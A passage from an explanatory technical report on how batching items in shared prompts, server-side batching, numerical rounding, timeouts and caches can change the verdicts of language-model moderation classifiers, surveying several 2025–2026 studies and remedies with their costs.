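On harm and grading, a new batch changed about one decision in seven for the five smaller models and one in ten for the four larger ones. The larger Gemma and GLM models had a smaller excess than the smaller models in their families, but for Qwen3 the excess shrank with size only on grading. Xie and Alanwar do not claim a trend, because they tested only one larger model in two of the families and ran the larger models on different hardware.

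Checking that a prompt is robust to small changes in wording does not show that it is robust to batching. In an earlier run on 2,000 random comments, renaming the labels on single items changed 24.2% of decisions for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters but only 1.1% for the 8-billion version. Batching the comments changed 24.0% of decisions for the smaller model and 12.8% for the larger one.

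The effect on verdicts was small for star ratings. A new partition changed the star rating for 16–21% of reviews, but about four-fifths of these changes, such as from four stars to five, stayed on the same side of the threshold. The task is also easy, and the models were rarely unsure. On harm and grading, items a model was sure about when it judged them alone still flipped between partitions 6–21% of the time, compared with 14–38% for items it was unsure about.

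Xie and Alanwar set three criteria for success before the runs. The one for generality required at least three of the five smaller models to show an excess whose 95% interval started at 2 points or higher on both grading and stars, the tasks they had added to their original harm task. All five models met this on grading, but none did on stars, where the intervals started between 0.6 and 1.3 points. Xie and Alanwar therefore limit their claim to ambiguous judgements. This matters for moderation because borderline comments are ambiguous, and they are the ones people dispute.

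All nine models have public weights and are small by current standards, so their figures may not apply to a commercial service. Xie and Alanwar report one closed system, which moderates comments on Chinese videos in batches of 16. On two public test sets, batching changed 9.2% and 10.7% of its decisions compared with judging each comment alone, whereas running the same batches twice changed only 1.7% and 1.5%. Xie and Alanwar have not released the data, so other researchers can't check these results. The system answers separately for each comment, with the others as context, so earlier verdicts could not have caused the changes.

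### Order, slot and membership

Dividing the comments into new batches changes three things for a comment: its position in the batch, which other comments are in the batch, and the order of those comments. To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar compared each partition with four other arrangements. In each arrangement, they redrew some of the three factors at random and kept the rest fixed.

| Arrangement | Order of neighbours | Slot | Membership |
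|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the slot, reorder the others | redrawn | kept | kept |
| Reorder the whole batch | redrawn | redrawn | kept |
| Keep the slot, bring in new neighbours | redrawn | kept | redrawn |
| New random partition | redrawn | redrawn | redrawn |

A new partition and a reordered batch both redraw order and slot, but only the new partition redraws membership, meaning which comments share a batch. The part due to membership is therefore the flip rate under a new partition minus the flip rate under reordering. The part due to slot is the flip rate under a new partition minus the flip rate when the comment gets new neighbours but keeps its slot.

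For Qwen3-8B on harm, averaged over the three partitions, a new partition changed 14.9% of decisions, reordering the whole batch changed 12.8%, and replacing a comment's neighbours but keeping its slot changed 13.0%. Membership thus accounts for 14.9 − 12.8 = 2.1 points and slot for 14.9 − 13.0 = 1.9 points. The remaining 10.9 points combine the order of the neighbours with an interaction between slot and membership, which would arise if, for instance, hostile neighbours mattered only to comments near the end of the list. The interaction is present in both conditions of each subtraction, so it cancels out of the 2.1 and the 1.9.

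Keeping a comment in its slot while reordering the others separates the effect of order from the interaction. Xie and Alanwar held five slots fixed in each batch, including the first. Reordering the other comments changed 4.0% of decisions in the first slot, against 9.9–11.8% in the other four. This fits the two-route account, since the model judges the first comment before it has written any other verdict. The first slot made up a fifth of the measurements but holds only one comment in 25 in a normal batch, so Xie and Alanwar had to correct the results by reweighting them. After reweighting, order accounts for about 10.3 of the 14.9 points in the Qwen3-8B example and the interaction for about 0.6.

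Across the five smaller models on harm and grading, order accounted for 62–80% of the flips and membership for 0–14%. Xie and Alanwar also computed the shares for the underlying scores, which don't depend on how many items lie near the threshold. There, the order of the neighbours contributed 42–69%, the slot 9–32% and membership 1–25% (15% on average). The estimated interaction ranged from −7% to 18%. A true share can't be negative, but the intervals around the negative estimates included zero. The order share also includes numerical noise, because that noise changes with every new run too.

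Membership was a borderline case under their criterion, which required the share due to new neighbours at a fixed slot to be clearly above zero on at least two tasks for at least three models. By the measure they had fixed in advance, the share was 22–44% and the criterion was met, but that measure gives the first slot too much weight. After correction, the share fell to 10–30% and was clearly above zero on both tasks for only one model, or for three models when they also used comments that had kept their slot by chance. A later experiment, in which every batch was judged in nine different orders, showed that membership does matter. Its main effect accounted for 11–22% of the differences in underlying scores and was clearly above zero for all five models on both tasks.

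An auditor would therefore find most of the dependence in models like these by shuffling the items within a fixed batch. This would miss the dependence on which other items are in the batch, the part that is hardest to justify to a user.

### Editing the model's answer midway

Xie and Alanwar tested whether a batch affects an item's verdict through the neighbours' texts or through the verdicts already written. For each task, they placed each of 200 target items near the middle of a batch and, separately, at the end. They stopped the model just before it wrote the target's verdict, changed either the texts or the earlier verdicts, and recorded the new probabilities. The results for harm and grading are below.

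| Edit before the target's verdict | Target decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts from another batch, original texts | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts from another batch, original verdicts | 9–26% |
| Texts and verdicts both from the other batch | 9–22% |
| The model's own earlier verdicts, shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts from judging the same neighbours alone | 2–12% |
| Earlier verdicts all one level lower, where possible | 8–54% |
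| Every neighbour's text replaced by a dash | 12–41% |

The texts and the verdicts in a batch influence the model's decisions about equally. Their effects overlap, since swapping both together always changed fewer decisions than the two separate swaps added together. In seven of the ten combinations of model and task, it changed fewer than either swap alone. One explanation is that verdicts that don't fit their comments make the model less certain than it would be in either of the original batches.

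The smallest changes came from giving the model the verdicts it reaches on the same neighbours when it judges them alone. These verdicts fit the texts, so they would disturb the model less. But one would also expect this result if batching shifts the neighbours' verdicts and these then influence the verdict on the target.

The last of the three criteria applied to this experiment. At least one route had to change 3% of decisions, and both easily did. The procedure also had to reproduce the model's original verdict when nothing was edited, except where two verdicts were almost equally likely. It reproduced 97.8–99.5% of verdicts, but 10 of the 50 failures were not close calls, so Xie and Alanwar consider this condition only approximately met. The failures are too few to explain changes of 7–26%.

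### Why accuracy can miss the flips

Developers usually validate a classifier by comparing it with human labels, often using AUROC. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful comment gets a higher level than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the five smaller models Xie and Alanwar tested, batching changed the AUROC on harm and grading by between −0.033 and +0.010. Most of these changes were larger than chance would produce, but few developers would reject a prompt because its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.77.

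For the four larger models, batching appeared to help. On harm, GLM-4-32B's AUROC rose from 0.800 when it judged comments alone to 0.857 in batches. Much of this gain came from ties. When the larger models judged comments alone, they gave 36% to 52% of them the same level, and tied comments can't be ranked. When Xie and Alanwar used the models' average level, which has no ties, GLM-4-32B's gain from batching disappeared. A developer who looked only at the first comparison would have chosen batching, although 11.1% of GLM-4-32B's harm decisions changed from one batch to the next.

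Accuracy does not show these changes when two batches produce the same number of errors on different items. If a model gets 25 of 100 comments wrong in each batch and 18 of them are wrong both times, the flip-rate identity gives a flip rate of (25 + 25 − 2 × 18)/100 = 14%. The models in the experiment had error rates of 20–38%, and at those rates two conditions with equal accuracy could differ on anywhere from none of the decisions to at least 41% of them. Under Xie and Alanwar's threshold model, the flip rate also rises faster than AUROC falls when the context begins to add small variations to the scores.

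AUROC also does not reflect how many comments a classifier flags, because it measures only their ranking. The small Gemma model flagged 49% of comments when it judged them alone and 31% in batches, while its AUROC rose slightly. Batching can also shift the flag rates of different models in opposite directions on the same material. In the earlier run on random comments, this model flagged 58% of the comments that target a race when it judged them alone and 35% in batches, while GLM-4-9B's rate rose from 49% to 55%. Xie and Alanwar give no intervals for these two comparisons, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

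### Screening studies in batches of 20

Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, found similar flips in a different task, screening studies for systematic reviews. A systematic review gathers all the research on a question, and reviewers begin by reading thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which studies to keep. Hida and colleagues had two models make these decisions for 6,642 studies from five software engineering reviews, once with one study per prompt and once with 20.

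Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, changed its decision on 5.6% to 26.7% of the studies, depending on the review, with an average of 16.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini changed its decision on 1.3% to 14.0%, with an average of 5.7%.

A summary score can rise even when most of the changed decisions change for the worse. Hida and colleagues tested Llama on a review with 2,048 candidate studies, of which only 71 were relevant. Batching raised its F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46, although 85 decisions became wrong and only 29 became right. The F2 score combines precision (the share of selected studies that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant studies that the model selects) and gives recall more weight.

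In batches, Llama included 101 studies that it had excluded before, 29 of them relevant. It also dropped 13 studies, all of them relevant. Overall, it found 16 more of the 71 relevant studies but gave reviewers 72 more irrelevant ones to read. That may be a good trade for reviewers whose main concern is missing relevant studies, so the higher score is not simply misleading. But the score doesn't reveal that Llama dropped 13 relevant studies it would have kept if it had seen them alone. The same trade would look worse in moderation, where each wrongly added item is a person's post flagged by mistake.

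The direction of the changes also varied. In the four reviews where fewer than one study in five was relevant, batching raised the share of studies Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the only balanced review, where 53% were relevant, it lowered that share by 25.3 points. Perhaps the model drifts towards including a moderate share of the studies in any prompt. Hida and colleagues mention this possibility but stress that the design can't identify the cause, and a single balanced review is weak evidence for a pattern.

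The flip rates from Hida and colleagues warrant more caution than those from Xie and Alanwar. The prompts for one study and for 20 differ in length, wording and answer format, so some of the flips may not be caused by the other studies in the batch. Xie and Alanwar avoided this problem by comparing two random batches of the same size, whose prompts have the same form. Hida and colleagues also ran each condition only once, with one arrangement of the batches, so they could not directly measure how much verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated.

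A further condition gives indirect evidence of how stable the models' decisions were. It added a sentence to the batched prompts stating what share of the studies was relevant. Llama changed none of its 6,642 decisions, which suggests that it was very stable in that format. GPT-5-mini changed up to 9.3% of its decisions, so some of its flips between single and batched prompts could be noise or a general sensitivity to the prompt.

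Repeat noise of that size is plausible for a commercial model. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, screened the same 1,131 records twice with GPT-5.4 under nominally identical conditions. The two runs found almost the same share of the relevant studies but disagreed on 94 records (8.3%), including 29 relevant studies that only one run kept. With that much repeat noise, an 8% flip rate between single and batched prompts would not be evidence that batching mattered.

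### What the remedies leave and what they cost

One remedy, known as BatchPrompt, is to judge the same batch several times in different orders and take each item's majority verdict. Xie and Alanwar tested it by comparing majority verdicts from two batches with different members. Voting over three orders left 71–76% of the original flips, five left 60–69%, and nine left 52–60%. For Qwen3-8B on harm, the flip rate fell from 14.1% with one order to 7.6% with nine.

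Voting over orders can't do much better than this. It averages out the effects of order and slot, but every vote has the same neighbours, so their effect remains. In Xie and Alanwar's model, 4.5–8.9% of all items still flip with unlimited votes. Majority voting also discards information about confidence, since a verdict that barely crossed the threshold counts as much as a certain one.

Another remedy is to regroup the items into new batches each time and take the majority verdict, which also averages over batch membership. This makes verdicts more stable: two majority verdicts, each taken over three batches, disagreed on 7.6–13.7% of items, compared with 10.8–21.9% for two single batches. But the majority verdict often differs from the one the item would get alone. On average over the five models and two tasks, one batch disagreed with the single-item verdict on 16.0% of items, and the majority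 of fifteen batches still disagreed on 12.6%. Adjusting the threshold so that batches flag as many items as single-item prompts do reduced this to 10.4%.

A single-item verdict isn't necessarily more accurate than a batch verdict. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict from fifteen batches matched the human label in more than half of the cases where it differed from the single-item verdict. After the threshold adjustment, single-item verdicts differed from the batch majority about as often as verdicts from one more batch would. The argument for judging items alone is that the verdict then depends only on the item and the rules, and the operator can reproduce it if the user appeals.

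Smaller batches reduce verdict changes only modestly. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from the single-item verdict, compared with 12–23% with fifty.

Judging one item per prompt removes the effect of shared prompts, and a prefix cache can make it affordable. The provider stores its intermediate results for the rules and charges less when the next prompt begins with the same text. Let *S* be the length of the rules in tokens, *L* the length of an item, *k* the number of items in a batch and *c* the fraction of the normal price charged for cached tokens. Measured in tokens at the normal price, an item judged alone with a cache costs *cS* + *L*, while an item in a batch costs *S*/*k* + *L* without a cache and *cS*/*k* + *L* with one. According to Xie and Alanwar, Anthropic and OpenAI charge a tenth of the normal price or less for cached tokens on current models.

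The table applies this to the forum, with 5,000 tokens of rules, 29 tokens per post, batches of 25 and *c* = 0.1. It includes only input tokens and excludes the one-time cost of filling the cache.

| Method | Tokens billed per post, with cache | Without cache | What remains on harm and grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch | 49 | 229 | 11–22% of verdicts differ between batches |
| Majority of nine orders | 441 | 2,061 | 52–60% of those flips |
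| Majority of fifteen batches | 735 | 3,435 | 8.4–17.8% of verdicts differ from the single-item verdict |
| One post per prompt | 529 | 5,029 | No effect of other posts in the prompt |

An operator who can afford to vote over nine orders can usually afford to judge each post in a separate prompt. With a cache, separate prompts cost little more than voting, and voting leaves over half of the flips. Voting also makes the model write nine verdicts per post instead of one, and Anthropic charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens on the models in its guide.

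A single cached batch is still about ten times cheaper than separate cached prompts in this example. Separate cached prompts are cheaper than uncached batches only if *c* is less than 1/*k*. If cached tokens are a tenth of the normal price, that means batches of fewer than ten posts. Providers cache a prompt's opening only if it has at least 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. Rules of 200 tokens would be too short, so caching could not narrow the gap between 229 tokens for a post judged alone and 37 for a post in a batch. An operator who runs the model on its own servers can reuse openings of any length at almost no cost.

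To benefit from a cache, a developer has to put all the shared text before the message. Anthropic's sample prompt for a single message puts the message before the list of unsafe categories, so the developer would have to reorder it. A developer who can wait for the results, usually less than an hour, can instead give each message its own prompt and use Anthropic's half-price bulk service.

Operators with access to the model's internals can also keep many items in one prompt but block attention between them, so that each verdict depends only on the rules and the item itself. The labels and position information must also not reveal where an item sits in the batch. Most customers of a commercial service can't make these changes.

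### Where batching is reasonable

For easy judgements, the savings from batching may well justify the changed verdicts. Decisions on star ratings changed only 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points more often with a new batch than with a trivial change to the prompt. Obvious spam may be similar, although Xie and Alanwar did not test it.

Batching can also suit researchers who only need a total, such as the share of tweets that are hostile. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, although the small Gemma model's fall from 49% to 31% shows that they don't always. A researcher would need to judge a random sample of the tweets singly and correct the total if the single and batched shares differ.

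Hida and colleagues recommend a similar check for screening, which is to run a first sample with one study per prompt and compare the results with the batched verdicts. Operators can do this for moderation without human labels. They need only the verdicts from single prompts and from two random sets of batches, plus a repeat run to measure noise. If the flips are concentrated among borderline posts, an operator could batch the clear cases and judge the others alone. But a model's confidence would be a poor guide to which posts are borderline, because even high-confidence verdicts flipped 6–21% of the time on harm and grading.

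## Does it matter which other requests the server handles at the same time?

If an operator gives every comment its own prompt, the model's input doesn't include the other comments, but the server still processes that prompt alongside other users' requests. In most systems, the number of those requests can slightly change the comment's score but their text has no effect, though in a few designs the text can change the score too.

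In continuous batching, a server forms a new batch at every token. Suppose a comment arrives while seven other requests are in progress, so the batch grows to eight. By the next token, two of the others have finished and five more have joined, so the comment is now one of eleven. This keeps the hardware busy because new requests don't have to wait for the slowest one in the batch to finish. A comment passes through only a few of these batches if the model answers "true" or "false" straight away, but about 500 if the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before its verdict.

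### Why the order of addition matters

A computer keeps a fixed number of significant digits for each number, about 16 in the format that many programming languages use by default. In September 2025, Horace He explained the consequences in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post for the AI company where he worked. He starts with a simple sum:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

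0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The exact value of 0.1 + 10²⁰ has 22 digits. The computer rounds it to 10²⁰, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. He also took eight numbers whose true total is zero, added them up in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

A model's score comes from many long sums, and graphics processors divide this work among many cores. A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different answers for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4, depending on how the work is divided. A single core adding from left to right gets 100.4 at each step and rounds it to 100, so its answer is 100. If two cores share the work, one gets 100 + 0.4, which rounds to 100, and the other gets 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Their total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

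Batch size affects how the software divides the sums. A large batch has enough work for each core to do whole sums by itself. In a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results. For very small batches it may also switch to a different hardware instruction that adds in another order. The other requests only change how the software carries out the comment's sums, because their numbers never enter those sums.

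### A thousand answers to one question

Users see a language model's answers vary because other people's traffic keeps changing the batch size. The model's usual operations don't depend on which processor core finishes first, so a server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would return exactly the same answers. Thinking Machines Lab tested what had been a common explanation for the variation, that cores finish in an unpredictable order and the additions therefore happen in a random order. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and all 1,000 results were identical to the last bit.

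He calls a computation batch-invariant if it gives an input bit-identical results whatever else is in the batch. Standard kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the processor, are not batch-invariant. To measure the effect, he sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and had it always choose the most probable token. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. When he replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were the same.

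With the standard kernels, all 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". A classifier that answers in one word would have finished long before that point. However, one prompt is limited evidence, and this one was not a borderline moderation case.

### Batch size, text length and content

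A researcher has to control the server to separate the effect of how many other requests share a batch from the effect of what those requests contain. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) did this in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, using dedicated text classifiers rather than chat models. They trained 180 small classifiers for tasks such as sentiment and topic, and analysed the 158 that clearly beat random guessing. For each comparison, they kept the classifier and the text fixed and changed one property of the batch or the hardware. When they repeated a run without changing anything, the scores were identical to the last bit.

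| What changed | 32-bit numbers | bf16 | 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts in the batch | No label changed in 226,104 comparisons | One probability moved by 56.7 points | Larger effects than in bf16 |
| Content of the other texts, same length | Scores identical | Scores identical | Up to about 3.7% of labels changed in the most sensitive type of classifier |
| Order of the other texts | Scores identical | Scores identical | Scores identical |

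The bf16 format uses 16 bits and keeps only two or three significant digits. It is common because it halves the memory a model needs. A shift of 56.7 points is extreme, but it shows that rounding in this format can occasionally change far more than the last digits of a score. Even so, rounding changed labels mainly where the top two labels had nearly equal scores.

Kasa and colleagues also prove a limit on when a label can change. Let *m* be the top label's probability minus the runner-up's, and let TV be half the sum of the absolute changes in all the label probabilities. The top label can't change if

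*m* > 2 × TV.

If a classifier gives "harmful" 0.60 and "harmless" 0.40, *m* is 0.20, and the probabilities would have to move by at least 0.10 to reverse the order. This margin protects the decision only if the classifier picks the most probable label. Suppose a forum instead blocks comments that score 0.90 or more for "harmful". A comment that scores 0.905 leads "harmless" by 0.81, but a drop of 0.006 would still let it through.

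The largest effect came from the length of the texts in the batch. Software often pads shorter texts with blanks to give all the texts in a batch the same length. If the blanks go on the left and the model numbers positions from the left edge, a text of *L* tokens in a batch padded to width *T* occupies positions *T* − *L* to *T* − 1. A 12-token comment would take positions 8 to 19 in a batch of width 20, but positions 188 to 199 if someone else's message widened the batch to 200, so the model would receive a different input for the same comment.

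In classifiers built on GPT-2, an older language model that numbers positions this way, changing the padded width altered about one label in five, including some predicted with confidence. It altered no labels in classifiers built on BERT, which had the padding on the right. It also altered none in a newer Qwen3 model with padding on the left, because that model uses only the distances between tokens. Numbering each text from its own first token removed the problem from the GPT-2 classifiers, as long as they had also been trained that way.

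### When the neighbours' content matters

The 8-bit result in the table occurs because another user's text in the batch can change how the software rounds a comment's values. To store a value as an 8-bit integer, the software divides it by a step size and rounds. It may choose the step so that the largest value in the batch becomes 127. If the largest value is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and a comment's value of 0.634 is rounded to 0.63. If another text raises the largest value to 12.7, the step becomes 0.1 and the same 0.634 is rounded to 0.6.

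This effect grew with batch size and reached 3.7% of labels in batches of 256. That figure is for generative classifiers, which compare how probable the whole text would be under each label. They add up a score for every token, so errors can accumulate over a long text. Fixing the step size in advance removed the dependence, and using a separate step size for each text would also remove it.

Other requests can also affect the result in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Some implementations cap the number of tokens that an expert can process from one batch. If the cap is 64 and tokens from other requests have already filled all 64 places, a token from the comment has to skip that expert or go elsewhere. The text of the other requests matters because it determines which experts fill up.

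Mixture-of-experts models don't have to cap the number of tokens each expert accepts. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for widely used open-source serving software, lists several of these models, including DeepSeek-V3, among those tested for batch invariance. If full experts rejected tokens, the output would almost certainly depend on batch size. An outsider usually can't find out how a commercial service handles this.

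Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, can have the same effect by mistake. It rescales each feature by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. During training, both come from the current batch. In service, the model should use averages stored during training, but a developer can forget to switch it out of training mode. A feature with the value 5 then becomes +1 in a batch with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and −1 in a batch with mean 6 and the same standard deviation. An image's score could change greatly depending on the other images in its batch. Current language models mostly avoid this because they normalise each token separately.

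### Four studies of refusals

The main evidence on safety decisions comes from Kadadekar's May 2026 paper, which combines four studies of whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Most of the models are small, with one to three billion parameters, and none is a dedicated classifier. A refusal is also a longer text that someone has to label, so a different wording can look like a different decision.

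The first study compared answers to the same prompts at batch sizes from 1 to 32 in three models. Labels appeared to change for 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions, which suggested that batching affected safety more. But when Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes, he found that only 17 were real. The other 46 were scoring errors, often caused by a refusal in slightly different words. This lowered his estimate of the rate to about 0.16%, which is approximate because he was the only reviewer.

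The second study extended the comparison to 15 models and found no general tendency for safety answers to change more than others. The rate of safety flips ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. The method used to train a model to refuse didn't predict its flip rate, but the share of its answers whose wording changed did, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a label can't change unless the text does. Of the 240 flips with a direction, 159 were from complying to refusing and 81 were the reverse. The scoring was automatic, and the first study had shown that such scoring can produce many false changes.

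In the third study, Kadadekar kept the batch size at eight and varied which other prompts were present. He found no overall effect, but the study could reliably detect only differences of 4.7 percentage points or more. That is about 29 times the 0.16% rate from the first study, so an effect of the other prompts as large as the first study's batch-size effect would have gone unnoticed. He could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had run together.

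There were only 31 flips, and 28 of them (90%, with a 95% interval of 75% to 97%) were towards a less safe answer. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if both directions were equally likely. But the 31 flips come from three conditions, and the same prompts may have flipped in more than one, which would leave fewer than 31 independent events. Kadadekar considers the pattern worth monitoring but too weak to justify choosing which requests to batch together.

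In the last study, Kadadekar tested the cause by taking 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first study and rerunning them on one type of graphics processor. Of these, 22 flipped with standard kernels, but none did with vLLM's batch-invariant kernels, and the wording of every answer stayed the same. This is strong evidence that rounding caused those 22 flips, though only for three small models on one version of the software. The 40% rate can't be applied to ordinary prompts, because he chose these 55 for having flipped before.

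Scoring can also inflate the baseline. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts five times each to four models that always chose the most probable token. Another language model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts got at least two different labels. Larsen didn't deliberately vary the batching, and the labeling model caused some of the differences. For one of the four models, labeling alone caused at least nine of the 81 flips. An auditor who automatically scores a chat model's replies should expect similar noise between repeats, and it may be much larger than any effect of the batch.

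### From changed tokens to changed verdicts

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, counted changed tokens instead of changed decisions. They compared models' answers to the same prompts in larger batches and in a reference setup whose output does not depend on batching. Across five open models and three sets of mathematics and programming problems, batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens. They counted only up to the first difference in each answer, because after that the model is continuing a different text. In four of the five models, the replacement was always among the three most probable tokens.

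If batching changes 0.5% of tokens, the share of long answers that differ somewhere is much higher, and the share of verdicts that change isn't necessarily 0.5% either. If each token had an independent 0.48% chance of changing, the rate Chu and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of problems, about 62% of 200-token answers would differ at some point (1 − 0.9952²⁰⁰). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports that in a small model, batching changed 197 of about 30,000 tokens, or 0.7%, but 53.8% of the answers.

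Most of those differences would not matter for moderation. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" support the same conclusion, and a model can explain in several ways why a comment is an insult. But if the model writes only "true" or "false", a single token decides the verdict. An average over mathematical solutions is little help in estimating how often the choice between those two tokens is close, which depends on how many borderline comments the service receives.

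Whether a token can flip depends on the gap between the two leading candidates. Language models compute a raw score, called a logit, for each token, and with two candidates, a difference of *g* in logits gives the leader a probability of 1/(1 + e^−*g*). In one test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, using a 16-bit format more precise than bf16, all 62 flips among 32,640 tokens happened where the gap was below 0.05. A gap of 0.05 corresponds to about 51% against 49%. In bf16, the largest gap at which they saw a flip was 0.875, or roughly 71% against 29%. In the shared-prompt experiments, by comparison, one verdict changed even though the model had originally given it a probability of 0.97.

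They also found that the rate was very sensitive to precision. On the same 32,640 tokens, batching changed 320 in bf16, 45 in the more precise 16-bit format and none in 32-bit. Input length also had an odd effect. With inputs of 512 tokens, batching had no effect on one model at any batch size they tried. With 384 tokens, more than half of the gaps shifted in batches of 8 or 16, but none did in batches of 32. An auditor who tests only one input length might therefore see no batching effect, even if other lengths would show one.

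The closest direct measurement of verdicts is still Xie and Alanwar's baseline, in which 0.5–2.1% of verdicts changed without server batches. That is far below the 11–22% that changed when the other items in a shared prompt were different.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to train a model to make fewer close calls. They added a penalty whenever the leading token's logit was less than a chosen margin *m* ahead of the runner-up's:

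penalty = max(0, *m* − gap)

They set *m* to twice the near-maximum rounding error they measured, since rounding could both lower the leader and raise the runner-up. Compared with ordinary training on the same problems, the penalty cut the number of changed tokens from 197 to 128 and the share of changed answers from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips occurred at gaps as large as before, and the improvement didn't carry over to a different kind of task. They trained only models with half a billion parameters or fewer this way.

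In a moderation classifier, this penalty rewards decisive outputs whether or not they are correct. A borderline comment would get the same verdict more often, but the verdict could be wrong every time.

### Serving software that removes the effect

Batch-invariant kernels always add numbers in the same order. One difficulty is attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, because the software has to divide a long text among cores. Standard software might cut a 1,000-token text into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and into a different number of pieces when it is busy. Thinking Machines Lab kept the size of the pieces constant instead. With 256-token pieces, for example, the text is divided into three full pieces and one of 232 at any level of traffic.

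Two major open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this as an option. vLLM still labels its version as beta. An older edition of its documentation page listed the newest NVIDIA processors as a requirement, while the current one also covers older NVIDIA models and certain AMD and Intel hardware. The models tested with it range from 300 million parameters up to DeepSeek-V3. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that is off by default.

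The slowdown varies a lot with the software and the workload. The original post reported that 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a smaller slowdown for SGLang but still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. *BlockLock* (November 2026) is among the most recent comparisons.

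| Source | Method | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM, 2025 | 62% |
| LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025 | 34% on average |
| *BlockLock* | vLLM's batch-invariant mode, 2026 | More than 100% |
| *BlockLock* | Standard kernels with a fixed batch shape, 2026 | 5–7% |
| Kasa and colleagues | Batch-invariant matrix multiplication in text classifiers | About none for one text, 30–50% in large batches |

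According to *Detent* (2026), one reason for the slowdown is that both programs use a single conservative kernel for each operation, while standard software can pick the fastest one for each batch. Other customers' requests may slow down too. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed reproducible output forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

A faster approach is to keep the kernels unchanged and always give them a batch of the same shape, filling empty places if necessary. *BlockLock* and *CoRun* (2026) both do this, and *CoRun* reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. This approach works best when every request on the server needs reproducible output.

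An operator who turns on one of the existing modes may still see small differences. *Vosti* (2026) varied the batch size, the way the server splits long prompts, and its reuse of stored results, and found mismatched logits in both vLLM's and SGLang's modes. A mismatch in the logits may not change a verdict, but turning on one of these modes doesn't prove that a service is separable.

Classifier operators have a simpler option, because they can see which scores are close to the threshold. Kasa and colleagues recomputed only the uncertain predictions in one fixed setting. They caught all 44 flips in a held-out test set by redoing 22% of predictions. A forum could do the same for comments near its threshold, and use the slower computation only where rounding might change the decision.

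### When the server is too busy

Heavy traffic can also change which program produces the verdict. Developers usually set a time limit for the classifier and decide what the application does when time runs out. The application might hold the comment for later, publish it unchecked, or send it to a smaller, faster model. If a slower model normally reviews what a fast classifier has flagged, the application might skip the review and keep the first answer. A comment that would be flagged when traffic is light could therefore pass at a busy hour.

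Each service makes these choices for itself, and their effect depends on how often the limit expires. The refusal studies don't measure this effect. In Kadadekar's kernel test, for instance, all 110 requests finished without an error, so no fallback could have caused those flips.

Kasa and colleagues moved their classifiers, without retraining, from a graphics processor with 32-bit numbers to an ordinary processor with 8-bit integers. This changed about 0.3% of the BERT classifiers' labels and an average of 5.6% of the fully generative classifiers' labels, with a worst case of 39%. An operator who sent overflow traffic to a compressed copy of the same model could see changes of roughly this size, and sending it to a different model could change far more labels.

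Rounding mostly affects comments near the threshold, but a timeout can let through even an explicit threat if the filter never checks the comment. When obvious violations occasionally pass, especially when responses are slow, a fallback or a skipped filter is a more likely cause than rounding. An auditor should therefore record the response time, any error message and the model's name, if the service returns it, with every verdict.

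## How can earlier queries change later verdicts?

An earlier query can affect a later verdict even if the two never share a prompt or a server batch, because the service may have stored something from the earlier one. Caches save work, and their designers usually expect them to leave the answers unchanged. Operators also keep records, such as a user's past violations, for use in later decisions.

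Three kinds of cache matter here. They differ in how much work a hit (a successful match) saves.

| Cache | What it stores | What counts as a match | What a hit can do to the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix cache | The model's intermediate results for the opening of a prompt | An identical opening | Shift the score slightly through rounding |
| Verdict cache | The final verdict on an input | An identical input | Repeat a verdict that a fresh computation might not give |
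| Semantic cache | An earlier answer and a numerical summary of its query | A sufficiently similar query | Give an item the verdict on a different item |

### Prefix caches

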